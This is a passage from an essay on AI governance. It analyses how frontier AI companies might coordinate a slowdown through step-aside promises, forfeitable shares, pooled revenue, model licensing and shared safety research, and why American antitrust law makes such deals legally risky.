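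The payments would also have to match what each rival gave up, which has little to do with world output. Setting payments this way would undermine the legal case for the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can sign it under American company law because the expected cost is low and courts tolerate reasonable corporate gifts. A payment large enough to hold back a serious competitor would be expensive and would not be a gift, so directors would have to justify it as a purchase, which creates a problem under antitrust law.

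### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to give up a race without being paid. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

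The promise probably no longer means anything. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In them, OpenAI says only that it expects to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn the promise as of June 2026, when its website still carried the old Charter containing it.

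Even in 2018, no rival could have relied on OpenAI's commitment, because OpenAI would decide whether another project was safe enough and close enough to success, and could always claim to be closer itself. OpenAI is still competing, although some project may already meet the two-year condition. In November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot.

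By April 2026 investors valued OpenAI at roughly $800 billion, and stepping aside would destroy much of that value. A promise to step aside would be easier to keep if the company received shares in the project it joined, because its investors and staff would still gain if the project succeeded.

### Shares and pooled revenue

Shares in a rival would restrain a company much more if it forfeited them by racing. In the same illustration, suppose the leader is certain to win the prize of 100 if the follower stays out. If the follower owns a fraction *s* of the leader and keeps it even if it races, staying out is worth 100*s*. Racing is worth 4, plus the shares' value in the 90% of cases where the leader still wins, or 4 + 90*s*. The follower therefore stays out only if it owns more than 40% of the leader, whereas a little over 4% is enough if it forfeits the shares by racing.

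Ordinary investments between AI companies don't include any such forfeit. Google has put billions of dollars into Anthropic and still builds competing models.

Companies could also pool part of their revenue. Suppose a leader earns 80 and a follower 20, and they each put 30% into a pool that they split equally. The follower ends up with 29 and the leader with 71. If the follower then takes 10 in sales from the leader, it keeps only 7. Pooling makes competition less rewarding and pays the follower, much as the fur seal treaty paid former sealing nations out of the harvest on land. But to remove most of the reason to compete, the companies would have to pool nearly everything, and the leader's investors would be very unlikely to agree.

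### Chips that would otherwise stand idle

During a slowdown, companies could keep their data centres busy by serving customers instead of training new models. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else.

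This would be easiest for the leader, which has plenty of customers. Suppose a trailing company's customers need only 35% of its chips. If the 70% rule applies to the chips in use, the company can run only half of its chips (35 ÷ 0.7 = 50) and must leave the rest idle.

A licence to run the leader's model on those idle chips could help. The trailing company would earn money from selling the service, and the leader would collect a fee. Amazon already sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business while developing its own models. Such a licence might be enough for a company that mainly wants revenue, but it would do less for one that has told its investors it will build the best model in the world.

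Cash compensation would be very expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), though not all of that is for AI. If a slowdown idled a tenth of what they bought, and the equipment lasts five years, covering its loss of value alone would cost about $15 billion a year, far more than the ozone fund spends. Governments are unlikely to pay that to some of the richest companies in the world, so letting the companies earn money from the chips seems much more practical.

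### Sharing safety research

Trailing companies could also use the research produced with the 25% of computing power set aside for safety, because the AI Futures Project's proposal would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code. Publication is partly meant to enforce the set-aside, since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on making models more capable. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor.

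Companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The forecasters would therefore start at about 5%, allow some exceptions for secrets such as a model's design, and raise the figure if the arrangement worked.

Voluntary sharing has been fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The deal got as far as contracts before it collapsed, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. The two companies were roughly level, and both wanted more safety work. A company further behind would gain more from testing the leader's model, so the leader would have more reason to refuse.

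### Distillation as a way around the bargain

A trailing company can also get some of the leader's capability without joining a slowdown, by distilling the leader's model. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

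In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because it would have no newer models to distil.

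A company that can successfully distil the leader's models has little reason to accept limits in return for access. It can also undercut the leader on price because it has avoided much of the cost of research. But it would have less to copy during a slowdown, so it is less dangerous as a holdout than a company that can advance on its own.

The leader could encourage trailing firms to join an agreement by licensing members to distil its models, while trying harder to block everyone else. Members would benefit, and a model trained mostly on another model's answers is unlikely to end up far ahead of it. However, a company that later left the agreement would keep the model it had trained. The agreement would also need rules to stop members from using distillation to get around their own limits. The AI Futures Project suggests banning members from buying AI-generated data or training on their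 customers' data, since a company could otherwise pay an outsider to generate training material and send it back.

### Why American law makes these deals risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could be condemned automatically, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

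The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, it has some defence. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause dependable are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

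A safety motive might not protect a slowdown agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Paying a rival to hold back would look even worse. In 2013 the court allowed regulators to challenge drug companies that paid makers of cheaper generics to delay selling them. Pooled revenue and forfeitable shares would invite the same suspicion.

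On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay came out, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety fears are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei and Altman both knew the antitrust risk, because Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. They want triple damages. They still have to prove there was an agreement, and executives who publicly say similar things haven't necessarily made one.

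The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

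Congress has considered narrower measures. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage, as reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Permission to share threat information wouldn't cover an agreement to train more slowly.

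Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That is plausible for testing and research. But a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop consumers or state governments from suing, so it would give little protection to a pact to delay products.

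Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind trailing American companies, so nobody would need to pay them to join, although a licence or a share of revenue might make them lobby less against it. Foreign developers such as Mistral and Alibaba could still continue, at least outside the American market. Inducements matter more for them, and their own governments would probably have to be part of the deal.

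### Does the slowdown protect the front-runner?

Critics from different political camps suspect the leaders of wanting a slowdown to keep their position. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent, because those paid far less than the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs there, and those paid as much would be getting their money from people invested in the company.

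Amodei replies in his second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He argues that other companies copy its safety practices because they compete for the same recruits, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is a fair defence of his motives, but a sincere company can still propose terms that suit it, so the terms are a better test than its sincerity.

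Limiting every company to the same percentage of its chips favours the largest company. If each may use 5% of its chips to improve its models, a leader with a million chips gets 50,000 and a follower with 200,000 gets 10,000. A ceiling of 10,000 chips for everyone would remove that advantage. Limits on risk could also help followers, since a company with less capable models would usually be further below the limit and could move faster. But risk limits depend on assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule about chips would be harder to misuse in this way.

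Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. On its own, this would leave the leader with better research tools. If the leader also had to license its nine-month-old model to the others, all the companies could use the same model.

The waiting period in Amodei's second essay could also favour followers if it were longer for the leader. If Anthropic waited the full 90 days and the companies behind it waited 60, Anthropic would give up to a month of its lead with each new model.
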